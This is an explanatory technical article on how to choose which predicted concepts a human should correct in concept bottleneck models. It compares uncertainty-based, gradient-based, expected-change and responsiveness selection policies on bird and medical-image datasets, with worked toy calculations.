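# Choosing which concepts a human should correct in a concept bottleneck model

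## Concept bottleneck models and the problem of limited corrections

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two steps. It first predicts concepts, which are attributes that people have names for, such as the colour of a bird's wing or a bone spur on a knee X-ray. It then predicts the final label, such as the bird's species or the severity of the arthritis, using only those concepts. Most concepts are yes-or-no properties, and the model gives each one a probability. Researchers had built early versions for recognising faces and animals by 2009. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They converted ordinary image networks into two-step ones by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that ties each unit to its concept.

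A person can correct the concept values that the model predicts in the middle step, and such a correction is called an intervention. For example, a radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an imaging artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that one value, and the model then recomputes the grade.

Corrections take a person's attention, though, and the standard bird benchmark has 112 concepts per photograph, so nobody will check them all. Koh and colleagues' bird models get about 3% of concepts wrong, or three or four per photograph, so most checks would only confirm a value that was already right. Yet Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that a single wrong concept raises the misclassification rate on this benchmark by 25%. The problem is to find the errors that affect the classification without having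 a person check every concept.

### Two predictors and a small example

The concept predictor g maps an input x to a list of k concept probabilities, and the label predictor f maps that list to a label, so the whole model is f(g(x)). The k probabilities are the bottleneck because, in the plain version of the model, they are the only information f receives about x.

A toy model with three concepts and two species, A and B, is enough to show most of what follows. The concepts are a barred wing, a pale belly and a hooked bill, or wing, belly and bill for short. The label predictor is

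chance of A = sigmoid(4 wing + 3 belly + 0.2 bill − 5),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For one particular photograph, g outputs 0.70 for the wing, 0.95 for the belly and 0.55 for the bill. The sum is 2.80 + 2.85 + 0.11 − 5 = 0.76, which gives A a chance of about 0.68, so the model answers A. In truth the bird has no barred wing but does have the belly and the bill, so the true values are 0, 1 and 1. With these the sum is −1.8, A gets a chance of about 0.14, and the answer is B, which is the bird's real species.

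| Concepts corrected | Sum | Chance of A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.76 | 0.68 | A |
| wing | −2.04 | 0.12 | B |
| belly | 0.91 | 0.71 | A |
| bill | 0.85 | 0.70 | A |
| belly and bill | 1.00 | 0.73 | A |
| all three | −1.80 | 0.14 | B |

Only the correction to the wing changes the model's answer. The other two corrections are true, but they push the model slightly further in the wrong direction, because this bird has a pale belly and a hooked bill, and both count towards A.

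Computationally, a correction is a small operation. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, write it with a mask μ that holds a 1 for each concept the human has answered and a 0 for the rest. The value that f receives for concept i is then

μᵢ × (true value) + (1 − μᵢ) × (predicted value).

After a correction, only f has to run again, not the concept predictor g, and in the plain model the uncorrected concepts keep their old predictions. On the bird data, Shin and colleagues put a human answer at about 0.7 seconds per concept, a run of g at about 19 milliseconds and a run of f at 0.03 milliseconds.

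Corrections are harder to enter when f takes raw scores (logits) as input instead of probabilities. A concept's true value, 1 or 0, corresponds to an infinite logit, so it can't be copied in directly. For their bird models, Koh and colleagues instead used the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training data for a "yes" and the 5th percentile for a "no". They suspected that this workaround was part of the reason some of their models responded poorly to corrections. When f took probabilities, corrections worked better, but the jointly trained model's error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

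### Four datasets

Most of the evidence on which concept to correct comes from one collection of bird photographs and three of medical images. Experiments on these datasets usually simulate the human by answering each query with the value stored in the dataset.

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species for which crowdworkers marked 312 binary attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour. Koh and colleagues found the marks noisy, so they gave every bird of a species the majority value for that species and dropped the attributes that then occurred in fewer than ten species, which left 112. This makes the benchmark easier than real life, because a simulated human who reports the typical wing colour of the species, whatever the photograph shows, reveals part of the label. Shin and colleagues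 reached zero error after correcting every concept, and Koh and colleagues call their own CUB results optimistic.

CheXpert is a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, wrote a rule-based program that extracts 14 observations from each radiologist's report. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) uses one of these, "No Finding", as the label to predict and the other 13 as concepts. The program marks "No Finding" when it finds no positive or uncertain pathology, so the concepts almost determine the label. They don't fully determine it because Chauhan and colleagues counted uncertain findings as absent. An X-ray whose only finding is uncertain therefore has no pathology among its concepts but is still labeled "abnormal".

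The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) followed 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 and took yearly X-rays of both knees, according to NYU Data Catalog's *Osteoarthritis Initiative* entry. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's score of arthritis severity, which Koh and colleagues reduced to four levels by merging the lowest two. The concepts are ten ordinal (graded, not yes-or-no) findings that describe bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. Radiologists use such findings to assign the grade. Unlike the CUB attributes, these findings vary between patients with the same label.

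The skin images come from *SkinCon* (2023), in which dermatologists labeled 3,230 photographs of skin disease for 48 clinical concepts. Only 22 of the concepts occur in at least 50 images, and Shin and colleagues used those 22 to predict whether a lesion is benign or malignant. The classes are split 87% to 13%, so they report the average of the two per-class error rates.

### Training and leakage

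How well a model responds to corrections depends on how its two parts were trained. In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images, and f learns separately to predict the label from the true concept values, so it receives g's predictions only at test time. In joint training, g and f learn together by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error, and f takes g's predictions as input. Koh and colleagues also tried sequential training, in which g learns first and f then learns from the trained g's outputs.

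Joint training gives the better classifier when nobody corrects the concepts. On CUB the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test photographs and the independent one 24.0%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network without concepts. Corrections reverse the order. On the knee X-rays the independent model did slightly worse than the others at the start and best once all ten concepts held their true values, and on CUB too it gained more from corrections. This is expected, because an independently trained f learns only from true concept values, so every correction brings its input closer to its training data, whereas a jointly trained f learns only from predictions, so a corrected value is unlike the inputs it was trained on. When Koh and colleagues set λ very low on the knee data, so that training gave little weight to concept accuracy, replacing the predictions with the true values slightly increased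 the error.

One problem with joint models is leakage, where the predicted concept values carry information about the label beyond what the concepts mean. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of classifying cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so these two concepts cannot distinguish them. But the concept predictor g can learn to output a slightly higher probability for fur when the image shows a cat, and for the tail when it shows a dog. The label predictor f can then learn to get the label right by comparing the two probabilities. If a person correctly sets the value for fur to 1, this removes the signal that f relied on.

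*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives this a measure:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is entropy, the uncertainty about the label y. The first term is the uncertainty left when one knows the yes-or-no concept values c, and the second is the uncertainty left when one also knows the predicted probabilities ĉ. If the probabilities add no information about y beyond c, the difference is zero.

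Joint training is not the only cause of leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on data from which they had removed every four and five. The true concept values were therefore always "no" and useless for the task. They trained g without the odd-or-even labels, yet an f that took g's probabilities as input reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability of "four" reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and that distance provides considerable information about which digit it is. An f trained on true yes-or-no values cannot learn to use this information, so researchers generally regard independent models as nearly free of leakage.

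*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes the view, held in most of the literature, that leakage is a defect to remove. The argument is convincing when the concepts leave out something that the label depends on, because a model without leakage then cannot be accurate. On a version of CUB cut down to 22 concepts, an independent model reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled units beside the concepts reached 73.3% and still improved as concepts were corrected. That result depended on an added training penalty for label errors made after every concept is set to its true value; some leaky models without the penalty hardly responded to corrections. Leakage therefore does not by itself rule out useful corrections. In the plain model, however, each concept is a single number, so correcting it overwrites any other information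 that number carried.

### Policies, budgets and the correction curve

A selection policy is a rule that chooses the next concept for the human to check. In Chauhan and colleagues' version, the policy takes the two predictors and the concepts corrected so far, with their true values, and returns one of the remaining concepts. The human supplies its true value, and the process repeats until the budget runs out. Each concept has its own cost, and the total for a case may not exceed a limit B. When every concept costs the same, the budget is a cap on the number of concepts corrected per case, which is how *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines it. Shin and colleagues also consider a budget shared across a batch of cases, so that hard cases can use more of it than easy ones.

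With a fixed order, the human answers the same questions in the same sequence for every case. An adaptive policy bases each question on the probabilities that g produced for the current image and the answers the human has given so far. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the two kinds static and dynamic.

Researchers compare policies by their correction curves, which plot accuracy or error against the number (or total cost) of corrections. The left end of the curve is the model working alone, and the right end is the model with every concept corrected. For a given model, f receives the same inputs at each end regardless of the order of corrections, so policies differ only in how quickly the curve moves between the two ends. Error can remain high even at the right end. Shin and colleagues measured an error of around 29% with all 22 skin concepts corrected.

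In the toy bird example, the model reaches the right answer after one correction if the policy picks the wing first, and after three if it picks the wing last. A random policy picks the wing first a third of the time and within the first two corrections two thirds of the time.

### Random choice, the fixed order and the greedy oracle

Random choice is the simplest baseline, and informed policies generally beat it. Koh and colleagues used it for CUB, drawing whole groups of attributes at random, so that one query revealed, for example, everything about the wing colour. They chose at random because the final CUB model is commonly retrained on the training and validation images together, which leaves no separate images for working out an order for the queries. They conceded that many of the random queries were probably irrelevant to the bird.

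For the knee X-rays they did have a validation set, which they used to build a fixed order for correcting concepts. They corrected each concept on its own across the validation images, measured how much the predicted grade improved, and sorted the concepts from largest gain to smallest. On a grade that runs from 0 to 3, correcting just the first two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

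Because this ranking scores each concept separately, two findings that tend to appear together can both rank near the top, even though the second adds little once the first is known. The fixed order that Chauhan and colleagues used as a baseline, called Greedy, avoids this by picking the best single concept, then the concept that helps most once the first is corrected, and so on. Results for "the fixed order" in different papers may therefore refer to different lists.

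Either list is based on an average over many cases, so its order can be wrong for an individual case. If g usually gets the wing right and the belly wrong on the validation birds, a fixed order would always begin with the belly, and the first correction would be wasted for the toy bird. Koh and colleagues recognized this limitation and left open whether "adaptive strategies that query for the concepts that maximize expected information gain" for the individual test case would make corrections more effective.

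To judge how much an adaptive policy could gain, Chauhan and colleagues introduced a greedy oracle, which they call Skyline. It uses information that no real policy has: the true label and the true value of every concept. At each step it tries every remaining concept in turn, fills in the true value, runs f, and keeps the concept that gives the true label the highest probability. In symbols, with S for the set of concepts already corrected and y for the true label, it picks

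i* = argmaxᵢ f(concept values with S and i corrected)ᵧ.

On CUB, CheXpert and OAI it stayed noticeably above the fixed order and above their own adaptive policy.

The oracle's curve only approximates the best that any policy could do, because the oracle looks just one step ahead. Suppose two rival species both score above the true one, and one correction would eliminate the first rival while another would eliminate the second. Neither correction alone would make the true species score highest, so the oracle may first correct some third concept that raises the true species' probability a little more. A search over all possible orders would find this pair, but 28 groups of attributes have about 3 × 10²⁹ orders. This problem cannot arise in the toy model, because each correction shifts the sum by a fixed amount regardless of the others.

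The toy model shows another weakness. The oracle first picks the wing, which raises the chance of B to 0.885. If it has to continue, it picks the bill, which lowers the chance to 0.875, and then the belly, which lowers it to 0.858. Chauhan and colleagues saw such declines in their real curves and attributed them to the oracle's one-step search and to concepts that were very rare in the model's training data.

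The oracle can also overstate the room for improvement, because it chooses a question using the answer. The wing is the right choice for the toy bird only because its true value is 0. If it were 1, the correction would raise the chance of A from 0.68 to 0.88 and leave the predicted class unchanged. A real policy has the same prediction of 0.70 in both cases and must choose before the true value is revealed.

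## Asking about the concept the model is least sure of

The simplest way to choose a question from g's probabilities is to ask about the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. Shin and colleagues define this uncertainty score by entropy. For a yes-or-no concept with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If a model predicts that a binary concept is present with probability p, the entropy of that prediction is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5. Entropy falls equally on both sides of the peak, so ranking concepts by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by 1/|p − 0.5|, which Shin and colleagues use for binary concepts. Entropy also works for concepts with more than two values, such as the graded findings on a knee X-ray.

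The table below gives the scores for the toy bird. The last column shows the distance between the prediction and the truth, which is not available to any real policy.

| Concept | Probability from g | Entropy (bits) | True value | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bill | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.45 |
| wing | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.70 |
| belly | 0.95 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.05 |

The policy picks the bill first, and the answer stays wrong. Only the second question, about the wing, changes it to B.

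The idea comes from active learning, where a program selects which training examples a person should label. Shin and colleagues trace their score to a 1994 paper by Lewis and Catlett, *Heterogeneous Uncertainty Sampling for Supervised Learning*, in which the program selects the examples whose class is most uncertain. That program is learning to predict the class itself, whereas a concept in a concept bottleneck model is an intermediate value that may not matter for the label.

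The score takes little compute because it needs no validation images and no extra runs of f. In the plain model, correcting one concept doesn't change the other concepts' probabilities, so the order of the questions is fixed once g has run and depends on the image but not on the human's answers.

### The argument for the score

The reasoning behind the score has two premises and a conclusion:

1. g is wrong more often about the concepts it is unsure of.
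2. Correcting a wrong concept improves the label prediction.
3. So the human should look at the unsure concepts first.

There is clearly something to this, since on CUB Shin and colleagues needed 12 corrections to halve the error with the uncertainty score and 43 with random choice. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn the argument into a derivation, which makes it easier to see what it assumes. They measure the benefit of correcting concept i by the fall in the loss, the penalty for a bad label prediction. For small changes and a linear f, this is roughly the average of

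|wᵢ × (slope of the loss) × (pᵢ − cᵢ)|,

where wᵢ is the weight that f gives the concept and cᵢ is its true value. They then assume that all the weights are about the same size and that the slope is bounded, which leaves the average of |pᵢ − cᵢ|. If g's probabilities are accurate, the true value is 1 with probability p, which makes the error 1 − p, and 0 with probability 1 − p, which makes the error p. The expected error is therefore

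p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

Like entropy, this peaks at 0.5 and falls off equally on both sides, so the two give the same ranking.

The assumption of equal weights fails badly in the toy model, where the wing's weight is twenty times the bill's. Taking the absolute value also assumes that a true correction always improves the label prediction. Without the absolute value, the product can be negative, which means that a true correction makes the prediction worse, as happens with the belly and the bill.

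Park and colleagues grant that equal weights and a steady link between entropy and error may not hold strictly, but they cite a correlation as support. That correlation is between a concept's entropy and the accuracy the concept lost when they corrupted the training labels, not between entropy and the benefit of correcting the concept. It also appeared only among the roughly 23% of concepts that lost more accuracy than average.

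### Calibration

Whether unsure predictions are more often wrong depends on calibration. If a concept predictor is calibrated, then, for example, 70% of the concepts to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are present. If g is calibrated, rounding its probabilities to yes or no would give the wrong answer for 45% of predictions like the toy bird's bill, 30% of those like the wing and 5% of those like the belly. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) defines the calibration error at a given predicted probability as that probability minus the actual frequency. A classifier that is right 80% of the time when it outputs 0.9 has an error of +0.1, so it is overconfident at that level. The usual summary, the expected calibration error, averages the size of this error over all predictions.

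Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured calibration error for a standard model that passes yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor f. The error was 2.4% on CUB and 4.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects and animals. It was 22.4% on a synthetic dataset where the model got only 61% of concepts right. The low error on CUB is weak evidence that predictions near 0.5, which the policy asks about first, are well calibrated. About 80% of the concept values in CUB are 0, and the model gets 95% of all values right, so easy, confident predictions probably dominate the average.

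Poor calibration doesn't always hurt, because the policy only needs to rank the concepts correctly. If g is equally overconfident for every concept, and for both "yes" and "no" predictions, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when confidence is more distorted for some concepts than others, or for "yes" predictions than "no" predictions.

Chauhan and colleagues used isotonic regression to recalibrate g's probabilities for CooP, their adaptive policy, which is partly based on entropy. Isotonic regression fits a curve from the raw probability to the observed frequency and requires only that the curve never goes down. It sorts the predictions by raw probability and pairs each with its true value, 0 or 1. Wherever a group of predictions has a lower average true value than the group before it, it merges the two and assigns them their combined average. The resulting step function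 might map a raw 0.9 to 0.8.

Chauhan and colleagues fitted one staircase to all the concepts pooled together. This can correct a distortion that the concepts share. Suppose g's probabilities are too high, and the staircase maps 0.55 to 0.35, 0.70 to 0.50 and 0.95 to 0.85. The wing, now at 0.50, becomes the most uncertain concept for the toy bird, so the policy selects it first. But a pooled staircase gives concepts with the same raw probability the same recalibrated value, even if a raw 0.95 is right 99% of the time for bellies and 70% of the time for wings. A separate staircase for each concept could give them different values, though rare concepts offer few examples to fit it on. Chauhan and colleagues also fitted the staircase on the training images, where g probably makes fewer mistakes than on new ones.

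### Confident mistakes

Calibration holds on average, so even a well-calibrated predictor makes some confident mistakes. If g had given the toy bird's wing a probability of 0.97, the entropy would be 0.19 bits, the lowest of the three, and the policy would leave the one correction that matters until last.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained five concept predictors separately on CUB and ran them on a photograph of a groove-billed ani, an all-black bird. Their probabilities for "grey legs" were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Whatever the true colour, at least two of the five were confidently wrong. With four of these predictors, the entropy of "grey legs" is below 0.2 bits, so a policy that asks about the most uncertain concepts first would rank it low. The model also mislabelled the bird as a shiny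 cowbird, another dark species.

The disagreement among the five predictors is a useful signal. Their average probability is 0.52, which has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, while their separate entropies average only 0.32 bits. The difference, 0.68 bits, is epistemic uncertainty, which here comes from the choice of predictor and can't be measured from a single predictor's output. A policy that used the averaged probability would ask about the legs at or near the start. This requires training and running g five times, which is a small burden compared with taking up a radiologist's time.

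Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found that photographs with more disagreement about concepts also had more disagreement about the species, with a rank correlation of about 0.93. This could help decide which photographs need a human, but it is weaker evidence about which concept to ask about within a photograph. They did not test whether asking about the least certain concept leads to better corrections.

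### Training for better uncertainty

Another approach is to change how g learns. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to the usual training loss, which keeps pushing predictions towards 0 or 1 even when cropping has removed the relevant part of the bird from the image. Their loss draws a concept value at random from g's current probabilities and updates g only if that value differs from the dataset's. If g already gives the dataset's value a probability of q, the usual loss pushes g towards that value in proportion to 1 − q, and the new loss does so in proportion to (1 − q)² on average. At q = 0.9, these values are 0.1 and 0.01, so the new loss pushes g much less towards total certainty.

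In one of their examples, an ordinarily trained model gave "white underparts" a probability of 1.00 for a bird with a white belly. When they covered the belly, the probability dropped to 0.01. The model was confident both times, so an uncertainty policy would have skipped the concept. The model trained with the new loss went from 0.71 to 0.53, so the policy would ask about the concept first when the belly was hidden.

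Penaloza and colleagues then corrected the most uncertain concepts first in both kinds of model. The models trained with the new loss were more accurate on CUB and on a dataset of celebrity faces, but on a dataset of animal photographs the ordinarily trained models overtook them after roughly 8 to 15 corrections. Penaloza and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign of better uncertainty estimates. That may be right, but the new loss also improved the model before any correction, from 75.3% to 80.0% on CUB, so the higher accuracy after corrections could come from the better start, a better choice of concepts to correct, or both. Vandenhirtz and colleagues' model had a lower calibration error on CUB than the standard one (1.9% against 2.4%) and gained more from corrections, but it also uses each correction to update related concepts, which could explain the larger gain.

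*ReCBM* (2026) isolates the value of good uncertainty estimates more cleanly, though no human makes corrections. Its model refines the concept predictions using a separate uncertainty value for each. The experiment first flipped some predictions to create confident mistakes and uncertain correct answers. It then marked a growing share of the mistakes as uncertain and of the correct answers as certain, without changing the flipped predictions. Both concept and label performance improved on CUB and two other datasets. Knowing which predictions to distrust is therefore valuable in itself, but the experiment set the uncertainties using the true concept values. It remains unclear how much a model's own uncertainty estimates would improve the choice of corrections.

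### Ranking by the true error

Shin and colleagues' reference score, loss on concept prediction (LCP), provides a way to see how much there is to gain. It ranks concepts by |pᵢ − cᵢ|, the true error in the last column of the table above, and puts the wing first for the toy bird. It can't be used in practice because it requires the true concept values, which are what the human is asked to provide. Unlike the greedy oracle, LCP uses neither the true label nor f, so it differs from the uncertainty score only in using the actual error instead of the expected error.

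LCP ranks every wrong concept ahead of every right one, because a concept's error is above 0.5 only when its prediction is on the wrong side of 0.5. On a CUB photograph with four wrong concepts, it finds all four in the first four questions. Shin and colleagues found that LCP did exceptionally well on CUB, on the skin images and on synthetic data. Its lead over the uncertainty score grew when they made the synthetic inputs extremely noisy.

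Better calibration could close only part of this gap. Suppose g gives two concepts a probability of 0.7 each, but only one is present. LCP picks the absent one. A policy that uses only the two probabilities has no basis for choosing between the concepts, however well calibrated the probabilities are. To do better, it would need more information about the image, such as the disagreement between several predictors.

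### Corrections that don't help

LCP doesn't set an upper limit on performance either, because correcting the largest concept error may not improve the label. If g had given the toy bird's bill a probability of 0.1, the true error would be 0.9 and LCP would start with the bill, even though its weight is too small to change the label. Shin and colleagues add that LCP may not be the best choice for jointly trained models, whose f never learned from true concept values.

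Sometimes the human's answer makes the model's predictions worse. Shin and colleagues took CUB photographs on which g had every concept right, so corrections should have changed nothing. But when they followed the common practice of entering 0 for any attribute that the annotator can't make out, the error rose to more than seven times its starting level. This is a particular worry for uncertainty policies, because g is often uncertain about the parts of the bird that are hidden in the photograph. For one bird, CooP selected the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. The simulated human could answer from the dataset, but a person looking at the same photograph might not be able to tell.

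The irrelevant concept is easier to deal with because f is available, so a policy can check how much each concept affects the label. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, multiplied a concept's influence on the label by its distance from the value expected for the true class. On misclassified images, this took fewer corrections to reach the right answer than ranking by influence alone, but it requires the true class. *Measuring What Matters* uses a score that doesn't, so a real policy can compute it. The score multiplies p(1 − p), which is half the expected error, by the difference in the label probability between setting the concept to 1 and setting it to 0, then divides by the cost of asking. With all costs equal to 1, the toy bird's wing scores 0.160, the belly 0.029 and the bill 0.011, so the bill ranks last even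 though it is the most uncertain concept.

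## Asking about the concept most likely to change the label

The uncertainty score ranks the toy bird's bill first because the score doesn't use the label predictor f. But running f takes little compute, so a policy can test both possible answers to a question before asking the human. If the human says the wing is plain, the probability of species A drops from 0.68 to 0.12, and if they say it is barred, the probability rises to 0.88. For the bill, the two answers give 0.66 and 0.70, so asking about it is hardly worth a person's time.

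Researchers have turned this comparison into a score in several ways. The table gives five of these scores for the toy bird, using natural logarithms. The last column uses the bird's true species, which is B.

| Concept | Gradient contribution | Expected change | Expected entropy fall | Responsiveness | Potential gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wing | 2.80 | 0.282 | 0.257 | 0.30 | 2.80 |
| belly | 2.85 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.05 | 2.85 |
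| bill | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.11 |

All five criteria rank the bill last, but gradient contribution and potential gain rank the belly above the wing, even though the wing is the only concept whose correction changes the label.

### Gradient contribution

Shin and colleagues adapted this score, which they abbreviate CCTP, from methods that explain the predictions of neural networks. For concept i it is

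sum over classes j of |pᵢ × ∂fⱼ/∂pᵢ|,

where pᵢ is g's probability for the concept and fⱼ is f's output for class j. The derivative measures how fast that output moves as the concept's value rises. In the toy model, with the sum inside the sigmoid as the output, the derivative is the concept's weight, so the wing scores 0.70 × 4 = 2.80 and the belly 0.95 × 3 = 2.85.

These products are the concepts' own terms in the sum, so the score measures how much a concept contributes to the current prediction, not how much correcting it would change that prediction. The belly comes first even though g already gives it a probability of 0.95. The score keeps growing as p approaches 1 and is near zero when p is close to 0. If g wrongly gave an important concept a probability of 0.02, this policy would not ask about it until near the end.

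When f is linear, as in Shin and colleagues' CUB model, the derivative is the same weight for every photograph, and only pᵢ varies. Two concepts that g predicts are present with near certainty are therefore always ranked in the same order. The score also does not depend on how close the decision is. A wing concept with a probability of 0.70 gets the same score whether the other concepts have already determined the species or left it uncertain. According to Shin and colleagues, the constant gradient is why this score, unlike the others, gained little from moving questions from easy photographs to hard ones.

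On synthetic data, the score worked better when most concepts were absent. The prediction then depends on the few that are present, and the score identifies them. When about half the concepts are present, many contribute to the prediction, so a large contribution no longer shows which ones are worth checking.

### Expected change

The expected-change score (ECTP) weights the effect of each possible answer by the probability of getting it:

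The expected change in the predicted label from asking a human about a binary concept i is (1 − pᵢ) × D(label if concept i is 0 ‖ label now) + pᵢ × D(label if concept i is 1 ‖ label now), where pᵢ is the model's predicted probability that the concept is 1 and D is a divergence between two label distributions. The human is asked about the concept with the largest expected change.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, it is the sum over labels of P × ln(P/Q). It is zero when the two are equal, and it gives heavy weight to increases in labels that were unlikely under Q. Raising a label's probability from 1% to 11% gives a divergence of 0.17, while raising it from 45% to 55% gives only 0.02.

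For the toy bird's wing, "no" has a probability of 0.3 and a divergence of 0.699, and "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and a divergence of 0.104, so the score is 0.3 × 0.699 + 0.7 × 0.104 = 0.282. A "no" for the belly would change the label slightly more than a "no" for the wing, with a divergence of 0.713, but g gives it a probability of only 0.05, so the belly scores 0.038. Either answer about the bill would barely change the label, so its score is about 0.001.

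The score uses g's probabilities as the chances of each answer, so confident mistakes still distort it, though less than they distort the uncertainty score. If g had given the wing a probability of 0.97, the uncertainty score would rank the wing last of the three concepts, but the wing's expected change would be 0.043, just below the belly's 0.047 and far above the bill's.

The score needs 2k + 2 runs of f for k concepts. On CUB that is 226 runs, or about 7 milliseconds at the speed Shin and colleagues measured, compared with 0.7 seconds for one human answer. Their formula for the total time includes these runs only once per image, so they rank all the concepts at the start and then follow that order. A policy could instead recompute the scores after every answer. Once the human has said that the toy bird's wing is plain, the belly's score falls from 0.038 to 0.006, because species B is now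 well ahead and the likely answer about the belly won't change that. There seems little reason not to recompute, since doing so through all 112 questions would take about 12,700 runs of f, or 0.4 seconds, while the human would need 78 seconds to answer them.

### Expected fall in entropy

Another of Shin and colleagues' scores, EUDTP, measures how much less uncertain the label is likely to be after the answer. They describe it as selecting the concept with the largest expected decrease in entropy, but the formula they print is

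(1 − pᵢ) × H(label if concept i is 0) + pᵢ × H(label if concept i is 1) − H(label now).

The printed formula is the entropy after the answer minus the entropy before it, so a useful question gets a negative value. But the paper also describes correcting concepts in decreasing order of score. In the toy bird example, the wing would score −0.257, the belly −0.039 and the bill −0.001, so the policy would start with the bill. The sign has to be reversed to match the description, as in the table above. The mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the experiments, because on one kind of synthetic data this score beat every other score that a real policy could use, which would be unlikely if the ranking were backwards.

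With the sign reversed, the formula resembles information gain, the standard measure of what a question is worth in information theory:

I(y; cᵢ) = H(y) − average of H(y | cᵢ) over the possible answers.

Information gain also equals the average divergence between the label distributions before and after the answer. So if the label distribution before the question were the average of the two that could follow, the expected change in the distribution would equal the expected fall in entropy.

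In a concept bottleneck model they differ because f treats a probability as an ordinary input. Given 0.70 for the wing, f outputs a chance of 0.681 for A, but averaging its outputs for the two possible answers gives 0.3 × 0.115 + 0.7 × 0.877 = 0.648. If the starting point were 0.648, both scores would be 0.280. Shin and colleagues tested a variant that would narrow this gap by drawing five random sets of yes-or-no values from g's probabilities, passing each set to f, and averaging the outputs.

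The gap is small for the toy bird, but it can make the entropy score negative, which true information gain never is. Suppose g gives another bird probabilities of 0 for the wing, 0.05 for the belly and 0.55 for the bill. The model then gives B a probability of 99%. Asking about the belly would raise the expected entropy from 0.050 to 0.061, because the unlikely answer "yes" would make the model noticeably less confident. The entropy score would therefore rank this question below one that has no effect. This is a problem when the model is confident and wrong, because it then needs a correction that first lowers its confidence.

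### An earlier system that asked people about birds

*Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010) describes a system for identifying birds that chooses its questions by information gain, a strategy that Koh and colleagues left for future work in 2020. Branson, Wah and colleagues describe their system as a visual version of the game of twenty questions. It was meant for people who can see that a bird has a yellow breast but don't know which species that suggests.

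The system starts with a computer vision program that gives each species a probability. It also has a statistical model of how people describe each species, built from crowdworkers' answers. After each answer, it multiplies each species' probability by the chance that a person looking at that species would give that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It then asks the question that it expects to reduce entropy over species the most.

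Hays's lecture slides, *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, summarise the results on 6,033 photographs of 200 bird species, with 25 questions covering 288 attributes. Computer vision alone identified the right species 19% of the time, the questions alone 66%, and both together 69%. When users could stop as soon as the system showed the right bird, adding vision cut the average number of questions from 11.11 to 6.43. Hays points out that this assumes people always recognise the right species when they see it.

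In *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014) added multiple-choice questions and requests such as "click on the beak" to the system, and selected questions to minimise the expected time a person would need. Identifying a bird on CUB took 20.5 seconds on average, down from 58.4 in their previous version. Better question formats and much better computer vision both contributed. They also tried the system with 27 people.

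This design avoids two weaknesses of the concept bottleneck scores. It treats a human answer as evidence that may be mistaken, whereas a correction in a concept bottleneck model overwrites the predicted value. Each answer also changes the species probabilities, which changes the predicted answers about every other attribute. In the plain concept bottleneck model, correcting the wing to barred has no effect on g's probability for the belly. However, the older system needs a model of how people answer for every species.

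### Responsiveness and potential gain

For its robot benchmark, *Measuring What Matters* scores each concept by its responsiveness, the probability that correcting the concept would flip the predicted label. For the toy bird, only a plain wing or a dark belly would flip the answer from A to B, so the wing scores 0.30, the belly 0.05, and the bill zero. The paper chose this score over other published ones because it targets the concepts most likely to change the prediction.

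Responsiveness can also be computed for a set of concepts S. It is the total probability of the combinations of answers that would flip the label, where each combination's probability is the product of g's probabilities for its answers, treating the concepts as independent. With two questions allowed, the best set for the toy bird is the wing and the belly. The label stays at A only if both are present, so the responsiveness is 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.335. The policy asks about a case only if some set within the budget scores above 0.2, so it also decides which cases a person should look at.

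The number of sets to score grows quickly. With up to three questions, 12 concepts give 298 sets, and CUB's 112 concepts give about 234,000. Another drawback is that the score only counts changes of label. It ignores an answer that lowers the chance of A from 0.99 to 0.51, although a second answer could then easily change the label.

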